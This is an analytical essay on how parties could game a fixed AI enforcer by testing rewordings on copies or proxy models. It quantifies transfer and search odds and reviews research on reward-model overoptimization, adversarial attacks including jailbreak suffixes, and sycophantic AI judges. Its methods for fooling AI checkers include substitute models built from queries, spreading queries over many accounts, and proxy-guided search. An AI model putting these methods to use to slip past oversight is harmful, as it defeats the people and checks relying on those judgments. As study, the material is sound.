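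They also tested for *ratings shopping*, in which an issuer approaches several agencies and uses the most generous one. Tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, particularly if the agency was S&P. But more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings, so shopping can explain only part of the collapse.

Griffin and Tang provide the best reason to doubt that arrangers got their ratings through software alone. They compared a leading agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of its own model. The agency often allowed a larger triple-A tranche than the model supported, and deals with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. An arranger can fit a deal to the model to get the largest tranche it allows, but any increase beyond that has to come from the people running the model.

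Ratings of mortgage-backed securities, which backed many CDOs, show a similar drift. *MBS ratings and the mortgage credit boom* examines 3,144 deals from 2001 to 2007, nearly 90% of those issued. Riskier pools generally got a smaller share of high ratings, so the ratings were informative, but standards fell between the start of 2005 and mid-2007. A model that never changed would have kept the same standards, though borrowers and arrangers could still have become better at exploiting it. The study does not isolate that effect.

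Access to the model also gave banks a way to influence its replacement. Financial Advisor's *McGraw Hill Defense Seen as Diversion Against U.S. Fraud Claims* describes the US Justice Department's allegations that the bank Bear Stearns tested an update to S&P's CDO model in 2005 and 2006 and pointed to the business S&P would lose by introducing it. S&P then allegedly delayed the update and later let some issuers use a weakened version. An analyst described another change in the model as a loophole "big enough to drive a Mack truck through". S&P settled the case in 2015 without admitting that it had broken the law. Investors have made related accusations in Australia, where Banton Group's *Further Amended Statement of Claim* (2023) has a chapter on how arrangers allegedly used S&P's software to structure and market deals.

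The rating agency episode is good evidence that well-funded parties will tailor what they submit to a decision maker's model if they have the model and the reward is large. It is a poor guide to how much damage this does, because the agencies depended on the parties they graded for fees and their staff could override the model. A public authority with an AI enforcer might have neither problem, but it would also have less room for the good judgment that rating analysts should have exercised.

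### Does a proxy's winner win before the enforcer?

The arrangers had the agencies' own software. A party with only a proxy needs to know how many of the descriptions that win on the proxy would also win for real. *Transfer* is the success, before the real enforcer, of a description found on a proxy. As a probability, it is

transfer = P(enforcer clears | proxy clears) = P(both clear) / P(proxy clears).

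Suppose the enforcer and the proxy each falsely clear 2% of the truthful wordings of the plating firm's forbidden plan, and 0.8% of the wordings are cleared by both. Out of 10,000 wordings, each clears 200, and 80 of these are the same. If the firm randomly picks one of the 200 wordings the proxy cleared and files it, the enforcer has an 80 in 200, or 40%, chance of clearing it. An untested wording has a 2% chance, so using the proxy makes the firm twenty times as likely to succeed.

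The result depends heavily on the overlap, as the next table shows for the same 10,000 wordings. "Overall agreement" is the share of wordings that the proxy and the enforcer both clear or both refuse.

| Wordings that both clear | Transfer | Overall agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 96.0% |
| 4 (the overlap expected by chance) | 2% | 96.1% |
| 80 | 40% | 97.6% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% |

A proxy that agrees with the enforcer 96.1% of the time is useless for this purpose, while one that agrees 97.6% of the time is very valuable. The overall agreement rate is almost no guide to a proxy's usefulness, because most of the agreement comes from the thousands of wordings that the proxy and the enforcer both correctly refuse. An authority that wants to know whether a public model would make a dangerous proxy therefore has to look at the false clearances separately.

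A proxy's strictness also affects its transfer. Suppose a lenient proxy clears 1,000 of the 10,000 wordings, including all 200 that the enforcer clears. Its transfer is only 20%. A strict proxy that clears just 50 wordings, 40 of which the enforcer also clears, has a transfer of 80%. The firm has to search longer to find a wording that the strict proxy clears, but this is a minor drawback if the search is offline.

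The firm can also combine proxies. Of the 200 winners in the earlier example, 80 would succeed. If a second proxy clears 60 of those 80 but only 30 of the other 120, and the firm files only texts that both proxies clear, its chance of success rises from 40% to 60 in 90, or two thirds. The second proxy helps, where a duplicate of the first would not, because its mistakes differ from the first one's while still resembling the enforcer's.

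All these figures assume that the firm picks at random among the proxy's winners. A guided search instead follows whatever raises the proxy's score, so it may produce a text that exploits a peculiarity of the proxy and has no effect on the enforcer. The transfer rate could then be well below 40%. It could also be higher if the search finds weaknesses that many models share. The overlap alone can't show which will happen, so somebody has to submit the texts to both systems, as researchers have done with AI peer reviewers.

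### Training an imitation

A firm can make its own proxy by training a model on the enforcer's past rulings. The statistical model that forecast Supreme Court decisions in 2004 was an early, very crude version of this. How well it works depends partly on what the authority publishes. The American Arbitration Association could train on 1,500 awards because it had them in its files, but its rules keep awards confidential, so an outsider would struggle to get them. The IRS publishes edited versions of its letter rulings, which an outsider could use.

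A more basic weakness of past rulings as training material is that most of them are presumably correct, so a model trained on them learns the law as the enforcer usually applies it. That helps a firm with a lawful plan, but a firm with a forbidden plan needs to know about the enforcer's mistakes, which are rare in the record and unlabeled. People also tend to file only one version of each plan, so the record may contain thousands of discharges but none described in two different wordings, which is the comparison the firm most needs.

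A firm can solve much of this by training its proxy on the enforcer's answers to questions the firm chooses, because it can ask about the exact wordings it cares about. Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the method on image classifiers in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They sent images of handwritten digits to a classifier hosted online by the company MetaMind, and trained a substitute on the labels it returned. They then looked for small distortions that made the substitute misread an image. MetaMind's classifier misread 84% of the distorted images, though the team had never seen its weights or training data. The rates were 96% for a classifier hosted by Amazon and 89% for one hosted by Google.

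Those numbers are higher than a firm should expect against an enforcer. Distorting an image of a digit is easier than rewording a plan truthfully, and an attack succeeded if the classifier gave any wrong digit. But the method is general. Building the substitute takes some queries, and after that the firm can use it to search for wordings as much as it likes without the authority noticing. If the authority limits queries, the firm may try to collect its training answers through many accounts. An official simulator would also supply such answers, along with reasons.

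Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found something similar with language models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They searched on small open models for strings of odd-looking text that would make the models comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models. When they allowed several strings per request, well over 80% of the requests got through to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but only about 2% to Anthropic's Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that one reason for the high success against GPT-3.5 may be that Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. If they are right, training on a model's answers can pass on some of its weaknesses as well as its style. The commercial models are long out of date, and an enforcer could easily reject gibberish, but the results differed so much between models that quoting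 a single transfer rate for language models in general could be misleading.

### Asking a general-purpose model

The cheapest proxy is a commercial model with the rule pasted into its prompt. The firm doesn't need a leaked copy of the enforcer or any training data, and the model's provider has already paid for the training. Descriptions that pass the proxy are more likely to pass the enforcer if different models often make the same mistakes.

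*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

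Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They found that models' mistakes overlapped more as the models became more capable, after correcting for how often two accurate models would agree anyway. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to answers from models that resembled them. This hints that it could matter which model a regulated firm uses to draft the description, though the experiment concerned answers to questions, not accounts of planned conduct.

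The 60% figure does not belong in the transfer formula, because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. An enforcer ruling on a forbidden discharge can be wrong only by clearing it, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The firm needs to know how often the enforcer is wrong when the proxy is wrong, and that rate could be very different on two leaderboards that both show 60%.

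A second mismatch is that leaderboards compare models across different questions, including hard ones that many models get wrong, whereas the plating firm has one plan and varies the wording. Two models might both find the plan difficult but be misled by different phrases, in which case transfer would be low despite a strong correlation across plans. Or they might both give too much weight to the same reassuring technical vocabulary because they learned from much the same text. The leaderboard results make some overlap likely, but they don't establish how much.

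Better AI models should make fewer mistakes, which leaves the firm fewer winning descriptions to find. But if the proxy and the enforcer increasingly share the mistakes that remain, a description that wins on the proxy becomes more likely to win on the enforcer too. Suppose the false-clearance rate of both falls from 2% to 0.2%, and they share half of the remaining mistakes. An untested description then succeeds one time in 500, down from one in 50. A description that has won on the proxy succeeds 50% of the time, up from 40%, though the firm would have to try about ten times as many wordings to find one.

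An authority may also unintentionally improve the proxy. Only a few companies develop the strongest models, and an authority would probably build its enforcer on one of those models. If the authority has published its rule and instructions, a firm that subscribes to the same model has something close to a copy. The provider might be obliged to keep that version available for years, because the authority needs its enforcer to stay fixed.

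## How the odds of a clearance grow with the number of tries

If the plating firm files one untested wording of its forbidden plan, it has a 2% chance of a clearance. A firm with a copy of the enforcer can test wordings until the copy clears one. The simplest method is *blind search*, which means trying rewordings at random, without using earlier answers to choose the next one.

Let *p* be the share of truthful wordings that win. One random wording loses with probability 1 − *p*. If the firm draws its wordings independently, all *n* of them lose with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one wins is

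1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If *p* is 2%, the firm has a 64% chance of finding a winning description within 50 tries and a 98% chance within 200. On average it needs 1/*p*, or 50, tries. Because the enforcer is fixed, the only randomness is in which wordings the firm draws.

A more accurate enforcer slows the firm down but doesn't stop it. If *p* falls to 0.2%, the firm's chance of getting at least one clearance is 33% after 200 tries and 98% after 2,000. A firm that has only a proxy must multiply that chance by the transfer rate, so with the 40% transfer in the earlier example, 98% becomes 39%.

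### Duplicate drafts and hopeless plans

The formula assumes the drafts are independent, but a language model asked for 200 rewordings will probably produce many that are nearly the same. Suppose the 200 drafts fall into 20 groups, and the enforcer rules the same way on every draft in a group. The firm has then effectively made only 20 tries, and its chance of a clearance is 33%. It can fix much of this by asking the model to vary, for example, the order of the facts, the units and the level of detail.

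A more serious problem is that *p* differs between plans. The regulator in the earlier example, whose enforcer cleared 20 of 1,000 forbidden plans, knows only that *p* averages 2%. The table shows three ways those errors could be spread and, for each, the share of the 1,000 plans that would win after a blind search.

| Spread of the errors | 1 try | 50 tries | 200 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
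| Every plan wins in 2% of its wordings | 2% | 64% | 98% |
| A quarter of the plans win in 8% of their wordings, the rest in none | 2% | 25% | 25% |
| Twenty plans win in every wording, the rest in none | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the bottom row, search is useless. The success rate of search can never exceed the share of plans that have at least one winning wording, and any variation in *p* between plans makes it lower than the simple formula predicts. The regulator can find out which row describes its enforcer by testing each forbidden plan in several hundred wordings, which takes little effort with an AI enforcer. Without this test, a low error rate on single wordings is very weak evidence that the enforcer will withstand search.

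### How much guidance saves

Guided search can take far fewer tries. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) gives the example of a fraud filter that scores each transaction from 0 to 1 and accepts it if the score is below a hidden threshold. Locating the threshold to within a thousandth takes on the order of 1,000 random queries, but only about ten if each query tests the middle of the remaining range.

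The plating firm could use the same trick to find the highest copper concentration that the enforcer clears. But wordings can't be ordered on a single scale, and a bare refusal doesn't indicate how to change them. Gaikwad finds that how much it helps to choose queries cleverly depends on the shape of the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs, and on where the inputs lie. In favourable cases yes-or-no answers are enough for a fast search, but in the worst case choosing queries cleverly is hardly better than choosing them at random.

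More informative answers can greatly reduce the number of queries a searcher needs. In Gaikwad's experiments on seven classification tasks, one searcher received the nearest input on the other side of the boundary along with each answer. It reconstructed the boundary with up to 200 times fewer queries than a published method that used only the answers.

A firm that runs the enforcer's own weights can also read the probability that the model gives to "allowed", as well as the ruling. Suppose the firm's description has ten sentences, each with four truthful phrasings, which makes just over a million versions. If each phrasing affects the probability independently of the others, the firm can improve one sentence at a time and find the best version in 31 runs. Real phrasings surely interact, so finding the best version would take more than 31 runs, but the firm only needs one that is ruled "allowed".

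### Rewording selects for error

A simple model shows what the extra tries are buying. Suppose the enforcer gives each description a score and clears it if the score reaches a threshold. The score is the plan's *merit*, meaning the score a perfect reader of the rule would give it, plus an *error* that depends on the wording:

score = merit + error.

Truthful rewording doesn't change the plan, so every version has the same merit. The version with the highest score is the one with the largest error in the firm's favour, so the firm's entire gain from picking the best of *n* descriptions comes from error.

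If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the largest of *n* independent errors is roughly σ√(2 ln *n*). Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use a version of this approximation with a correction for smaller *n*. For 200 tries, the uncorrected formula gives 3.3σ, while the true average is about 2.75σ. Increasing the number of tries from 200 to 40,000 raises the formula's value by only about 40%.

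The odds of a clearance grow slowly for the worst plans, which protects the rule against them. A plan with a 2% chance of clearance on each try has merit about two standard deviations below the threshold. A plan three standard deviations below needs about 740 blind tries on average, one at four needs about 32,000, and one at five needs about 3.5 million. Under this model, blind search mostly helps plans that are moderately below the threshold. A guided search could do much better, and so could a blind one if the enforcer occasionally makes errors far larger than expected under a normal distribution, such as when one odd phrase outweighs everything else in the description.

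Selection isn't always wasted in this way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive how much of a high score is real when candidates differ in merit as well as error. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the selected candidate's expected merit is

average merit + (score − average score) × Var(merit) / (Var(merit) + Var(error)).

If a firm only rewords one plan, Var(merit) is zero, so none of the extra score is a real improvement. If it also varies the plan, and its plans differ in merit as much as its descriptions differ in error, half of the extra score is real. A firm that tests different filters, months and volumes on its copy of the enforcer may therefore end up with a cleaner discharge, even if it cares only about the ruling, though rewording usually costs less than changing the plan.

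Some evidence suggests that AI judges are poor at ranking versions of the same thing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model transcribed 748 tables and revised each one over eight rounds, using an AI judge's criticisms. The process produced some better transcriptions, but the judge mostly identified them no better than chance, so the differences in its scores were largely error. That error doesn't matter to a party that needs only the judge's approval and not a better version.

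### What a clearance is worth as evidence

Suppose the enforcer clears lawful plans 90% of the time on one try and forbidden plans 2% of the time. A clearance is then 45 times as likely for a lawful plan as for a forbidden one, which makes it strong evidence that the plan is lawful. Search wears this evidence away:

| Tries by each party | Lawful plan wins | Forbidden plan wins | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
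| 1 | 90% | 2% | 45 |
| 2 | 99% | 4% | 25 |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 18% | 5.5 |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 200 | Nearly 100% | 98% | 1.02 |

If every party makes 200 tries, the authority learns almost nothing about a plan from its clearance. A clearance could even count slightly against the plan. If parties with lawful plans file their first draft while parties with forbidden plans make 200 tries, the enforcer clears 90% of the lawful plans and 98% of the forbidden ones.

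Scientists have the same problem with published results. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) considers a search for genes linked to schizophrenia, in which a study has a 60% chance of detecting a real link and a 5% chance of reporting a false one. A positive result from one study multiplies the odds of a real link by 12. If ten teams run the test and readers hear only that at least one succeeded, Ioannidis's formula gives a factor of about 2.5, and the essay's worked example gives only 1.5. An authority is in the same position as those readers if it receives the one description that passed and never hears about the 199 that failed.

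*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the same formula for the chance that at least one of *N* answers sampled from an AI system passes an imperfect scorer. In that setting, an answer that passes is just as likely to be right when *N* is 200 as when *N* is 1, because each new answer has its own chance of being right. But 200 wordings of one plan are all lawful or all forbidden together. Testing them is more like sampling answers to a question that the system can hardly ever answer correctly. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) shows that, for such questions, drawing more samples can make the scorer more likely to accept a bad answer. A forbidden plan is the extreme case, because no wording of it should pass.

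Repeated tries also help people whose plans are lawful. Suppose parties bring 1,000 plans, 900 lawful and 100 forbidden. With one try each, the enforcer clears 810 of the lawful plans and 2 of the forbidden ones. With 200 tries each, it clears all 900 lawful plans and 98 of the forbidden ones. The extra tries prevent 90 wrongful refusals but add 96 false clearances. That might be a good trade for a rule about the font size on labels, but it would not be for a rule about poisoning rivers.

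Most of the benefit of retrying comes from the second try, which clears 81 previously refused lawful plans and about 2 forbidden ones. The third clears 8 lawful plans and about 2 forbidden ones. On average, the fourth clears fewer than one lawful plan and about 2 forbidden ones. From then on, nearly everyone who gets a clearance by trying again has a forbidden plan. An authority could therefore allow a second or third attempt and keep almost all of the benefit, if it could prevent further ones.

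These figures assume that a wrongful refusal depends on how the plan is worded. If the enforcer gets the rule itself wrong, as the models Simpson and colleagues tested did with nested exceptions, a lawful party may never get clearance, however often it rewords its plan.

### When searching pays

The tables take the number of tries as given, but a party decides how hard to search. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) provides the basic model of that decision, a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs, and a Contestant, who can change an input before the Jury sees it. For example, a school might admit students partly by how many books their parents own, because that number predicts success. Parents who hear about this can buy books that nobody reads.

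Let *f(y)* be 1 if the Jury accepts input *y* and −1 if it rejects it, and let *c(x, y)* be the cost of presenting *y* when the truth is *x*. The Contestant's payoff is *f(y)* − *c(x, y)*. Turning a rejection into an acceptance raises *f* by 2, so the Contestant changes the input only if the original would be rejected and some accepted alternative costs less than 2. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) states the same condition more generally: a party responds only if the change flips the decision and costs less than the acceptance is worth.

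The Jury can do well in this game if gaming requires the people it wants to keep out to give up a lot. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer could avoid detection by removing a malicious link, but the link was the purpose of the message. A classifier that accounted for what spammers lose by gaming beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming. The plating firm gives up nothing comparable when it rewords its description, so this approach would help the authority little.

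The basic model also assumes that the Contestant knows the Jury's rule and can find the best response at no cost. This is a strong assumption about a loan applicant who has never seen the bank's software, but a copy of the enforcer makes it nearly true. The firm still has to find a winning text, so its total cost is the cost of the change plus the cost of the search. If each try costs *k*, blind search costs *k/p* on average, and it pays when

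c(x, y) + k/p < value of a clearance.

Suppose a clearance is worth $1 million, rewording is free, and each wording has a 2% chance of being cleared, so the firm needs 50 tries on average. At the IRS's standard fee of $43,700 per try, the search would cost about $2.2 million, more than the clearance is worth. Running an AI model is much cheaper. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, spent about £27 generating 1,642 pieces of code and testing them against AI judges, or less than two pence each. At two cents a try, the search would cost one dollar on average, and the firm would break even if only one wording in 50 million were cleared.

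When a try costs only two cents, an authority has to worry about enforcer mistakes too rare to appear in any ordinary accuracy test. It could ignore such mistakes if each try were expensive, because nobody would pay to find them.

One response is to raise the threshold. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a firm that judges applicants who can manipulate their scores, really improve, or do nothing. A firm that anticipates their behaviour sets a stricter threshold, which pushes unqualified applicants towards real improvement. The firm also leaves some room for manipulation, because it wants the qualified applicants who use it to get in after an unluckily low score.

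That conclusion assumes that improvement is more effective than rewording, as well as more expensive. A party with a copy may find rewording both cheap and reliable. If the authority in the river example raised its threshold by one standard deviation, the forbidden plan would need about 900 tries on average instead of 50, which would cost $18 at two cents each. The chance that a lawful plan is cleared on its first try would fall from 90% to 61%. The stricter threshold would hardly inconvenience parties who already search, but many honest parties would have to start searching too.

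### Research on selecting against an imperfect scorer

AI developers have studied a closely related problem for several years. They often have a model generate *n* answers to a request and keep the one that a second model scores highest, a method known as *best-of-n*. The second model is usually a *reward model*, trained to predict human preferences. The reward model makes mistakes, so the problem is to find how large *n* can be before the results get worse.

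In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller models to imitate it, and used those smaller models to select from as many as 60,000 answers. As the number of answers *n* grew, true quality, as measured by the large model, first rose and then fell, following the curve *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures how far selection has moved the output from the answering model's ordinary answers and grows roughly as the square root of ln *n*. The constants α and β depend on the scorer, and scorers with more training data gave better results.

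The formula for independent, normally distributed merit and error can't produce this fall, because under it a higher score always means somewhat higher merit on average. So the errors in the experiments must have followed a different pattern, with the very highest scores going to answers that the scorer had badly misjudged.

Later theory explains when this happens. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can be optimal for a well-chosen *n* under demanding conditions, but that its performance degrades once *n* is large. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or reverses direction once as *n* grows. They compare selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder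 has often overestimated the item's value the most. In one of their tests, the scorer was wrong only about the answers it scored in its top 5%. From about 50 samples onward, a more cautious selection method did about 10% better than taking the highest score.

Yano and colleagues treat selection as a race between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If scores are normally distributed, right answers lead at first when their average score is higher. But wrong answers eventually win if their scores are more spread out, because the largest of many draws depends mainly on the spread. The crossover comes at about

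n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²)].

The estimate is very sensitive to the spreads. If right answers average one point higher, the crossover comes at about 23 tries when the standard deviation of wrong answers is 0.4 points larger, and at about 3,000 when it is 0.25 points larger. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so the conditions for an eventual decline seem to be common.

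The decline can be large. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a small language model and selected from up to 512 answers. Accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% on one set of school mathematics problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. When they lowered the score of any answer that a second network rated as unusual, accuracy on the school problems stayed at 81.1% with 512 answers. An enforcer could likewise be less willing to clear unusual descriptions, which would probably lower *p*, but any clearance of a forbidden plan would still be an error.

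Training the scorer on more data improves selection slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of two answers. The best true quality that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They conclude that the process closely resembles choosing among independent normal draws with noisy information, as in the merit-and-error model. Selecting harder than the scorer's training data can support raises the score but not the true quality.

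*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) accepts that larger *n* favours answers on which the scorer and the truth disagree. But it argues that best-of-*n* looks much better if one measures how often the selected answer beats an alternative, instead of its average quality. This defence is reasonable for a chatbot but gives little reassurance to a regulator, who cares whether the discharge kills the trout, not whether one description of it is better than another.

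In most of these experiments, selection helps at first and then hurts, because some candidates are better than others. A firm that searches over many different plans might see the same pattern, but one that only rewords a single forbidden plan never gets the early benefit, because rewording cannot improve the plan itself.

Gozel's experiment more closely resembles the situation of a party facing a fixed enforcer. A model wrote short programs in twelve rounds of eight, and the two best from each round served as starting points for the next. Half of a program's score came from tests visible to the search, and half from an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel also ran hidden tests to check whether the programs worked. On one task, merging overlapping intervals, 90 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 while failing the hidden tests, and 93 of 96 did so in a second run. The search used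 no tricks aimed at the judge and had no access to the right answers.

The judge correctly described the faulty line as merging intervals that don't touch, but gave this as a reason for a perfect score. An enforcer could likewise read every fact in a true and complete description correctly and still misapply the rule.

These results are striking but not very general. Two of the four tasks showed no effect, because the model wrote correct programs from the start. On the fourth, 37 of the 96 programs fooled the evaluation in one run and 41 in the other, but both runs ended with correct programs. On the interval task, the gap appeared in the first round, so the search didn't have to find a rare mistake. The task resembles the plans in the bottom row of the first table, which win however they are worded. With a smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, only 4 of the 96 programs written for the same task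 scored well but failed the hidden tests. When Gozel asked the judges to solve the task themselves, the smaller one succeeded three times out of three and the larger one only once. The judge's ability at the particular task mattered more than its size, and checking that ability cost pennies.

An authority that finds such a weakness can try to fix it by rewriting the enforcer's instructions, but this may not work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports six rounds of adjustments to an AI judge of code quality, whose scores the researchers compared with expert ratings of 54 software projects. Four rounds of tighter definitions, score caps and added checks brought no improvement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, with no change to the criteria, raised exact agreement with the experts by about nine points, but the judge still matched them on only about 52% of the projects.

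## Whether rewording changes what AI systems decide

The plating firm's 2% is an invented number. Search helps a party only if an enforcer's rulings vary with the wording of a plan, and only experiments can show how much they vary. Researchers have run such experiments on AI systems that answer legal questions, referee games and review scientific papers, but none of these experiments tested a system that a regulator uses.

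An enforcer should respond to some changes in a description. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) separate changes that should alter the outcome of a criminal case, such as a different state of mind or amount of harm, from changes that should not, such as a paraphrase or an emotional tone. They report that existing legal models react to irrelevant changes and often confuse similar statutes, so a model can be too sensitive to wording and still miss legal differences. A test needs both kinds of change, because an enforcer that refused everything would be unaffected by rewording but useless.

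### Asking the same legal question nine ways

American judges often interpret a legal text by asking what its words would mean to ordinary people, and one federal judge has asked chatbots such questions. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers are stable. They gave 15 models 138 short disputes based on real insurance contracts. In one, a driver's policy covers accessories in or on the car, and a minor accident damages the navigation system. For each dispute, the researchers used nine formats to ask whether the policy covered the loss: a plain yes-or-no question, the same question ending in "no or yes", a negated version, four that asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and two multiple-choice versions.

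The nine formats are logically equivalent and present the same facts, so a consistent model would reach the same conclusion in all nine. The models did so in only 9 of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute.

Some of the inconsistency probably comes from models answering without regard to the contracts. If a model answers "yes" or "A" to everything, its answers count as "covered" in five formats and "not covered" in the other four, because negation reverses what "yes" means. A Llama model with one billion parameters split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes. GPT-4, whose answers came closest to people's, reached the same conclusion in at least seven formats for 125 disputes, but in all nine for only five. Four formats produced 67% of the minority answers. Three of them involved disagreement or negation, and people struggle with double negatives too. But even without those four formats,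 the models were unanimous in only a third of cases.

The enforcer's instructions contain the question, so a party that files a description can't choose it. The result is more of a problem for whoever writes those instructions, since an enforcer asked "Is this discharge allowed?" may rule differently from one asked "Is this discharge forbidden?" When the researchers added "not" to the statement that a policyholder was covered and asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whether it agreed, the share of disputes in which the model found coverage shifted by 44 percentage points. If a firm tests descriptions on a proxy and gives it the right rule but words the question differently, the proxy's rulings could also predict the enforcer's much less well than the firm expected.

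Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with more than 1,300 Americans who had judged the same disputes. GPT-4's answers to the plain question predicted the majority view 83% of the time, after the researchers used the human answers to set the best cut-off. Always answering "covered" would have scored 61%. The comparison doesn't show whether people would have been steadier than the models, because the researchers had human answers to only one version of the question. Most of the models are small or old, and the researchers read their judgments from the first word of each answer, which gave the models no room to reason.

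Some other experiments vary the text more freely. Purushothama and colleagues report that the legal scholar Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios and found considerable sensitivity to wording across models and training methods. Choi's method is closer to a blind search than the nine formats are. But five scenarios are too few to show how the share of winning wordings varies between cases, which largely determines how much a search can achieve. The Laboratorium's *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025), which summarizes an article against using language models in the judicial process, calls results in this field "brittle and arbitrary".

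### Citing the law and arguing the case

A party can also add legal material to its description. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested how models respond to legal sources that look authoritative but are wrong. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union act affects another, for example by repealing or extending it. They gave the models the relevant documents, and then versions with an altered date, exception or relationship between two provisions. The altered texts never stated the wrong answer outright, and the instructions allowed the models to disregard material that seemed misleading.

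The models tended to accept the false text even when it conflicted with their existing knowledge, and larger models were more prone to this. Molfetta and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better may also defer more readily to anything that resembles an authority. The models tested ranged from open models with 4 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In parallel tests on medical questions, verified sources reliably helped the models, but in law the models had trouble distinguishing useful citations from misleading ones.

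These altered documents are closer to a false description than to a reworded one. An enforcer would have the rule in its own instructions, so a firm could not easily misquote it. But regulations often refer to other regulations, and a firm could offer its own account of those. If the river rule relied on a separate guidance note to define "significant harm", a firm might do better by submitting an outdated version of the note than by rewording the facts. An authority could prevent this by giving the enforcer the note directly.

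Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had AI advocates of varying quality argue both sides of 15 appeals before AI judges. The appeals came from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, five from each, and at least one of the real judges had dissented in every case. In cases this close, a ruling that changes with the legal argument isn't necessarily a mistake. Suttle and Lillis argue that a fair hearing requires a decision maker who can be persuaded, but that always siding with the better advocate shows a lack of judgment. They also find that a judge model can appear more or less persuadable depending on whether it receives arguments from two opposing advocates or from only one, as it would if it were an enforcer reading only the applicant's description.

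The material around a description can matter as much as the description itself. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) is closer to regulatory clearance than most of this research because its models approved or refused requests under nine written public policies. The models sometimes read similar past cases before deciding. DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 percentage points lower after reading cases whose facts favoured approval than after reading cases whose facts favoured refusal. For a second model, Luna, the gap was 21 points. The models seem to have judged each request partly by contrast with the past cases, including requests that human annotators thought should be approved.

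The experiment gives little evidence that a firm could improve its chances of approval by describing a much dirtier plan alongside its own. Reading unlabelled cases that favoured refusal raised approval by only about 7 points compared with reading none, a change too small for the researchers to distinguish from noise. More importantly, if an enforcer looks up past rulings before it decides, the authority can keep it fixed only by keeping its case file unchanged.

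### Talking a referee out of a dice roll

In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persuasive player can talk an AI referee out of a required dice roll. Players of Call of Cthulhu, a horror game, describe in ordinary language what their characters do, and the referee decides whether an action simply succeeds or the player must roll. The rules require a roll when the outcome is uncertain and failure would have real consequences, and a referee who waives a required roll makes the equivalent of a false clearance.

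The CoC-Seduce benchmark contains 5,376 player statements, written by three AI models and checked by experienced players. The game's rules require a dice roll for 4,608 of them. Each situation comes in four wordings: a plain statement, a claim of expertise, faulty reasoning (the bricks have rough edges, so the climb will be easy), and a version that plays down the risk. Twenty-two models then acted as referee.

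On average, the models waived 9.3% of the required rolls. The rate was 3.6% for plain statements and about 11% across the three slanted wordings, of which spurious reasoning was the most effective at 17%. Almost all the errors favoured the player, since the models demanded an unnecessary roll in fewer than one in a thousand routine cases. In Simpson and colleagues' spacecraft scenarios, by contrast, the only errors at first were wrongful refusals, so an authority can't assume that its enforcer will err on the safe side.

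The average conceals large differences between models. The table gives the share of required rolls that eight of them waived.

| Model and release date | Plain statement | Spurious reasoning | All four wordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 9.9% | 27.5% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 8.3% | 43.1% | 21.2% |
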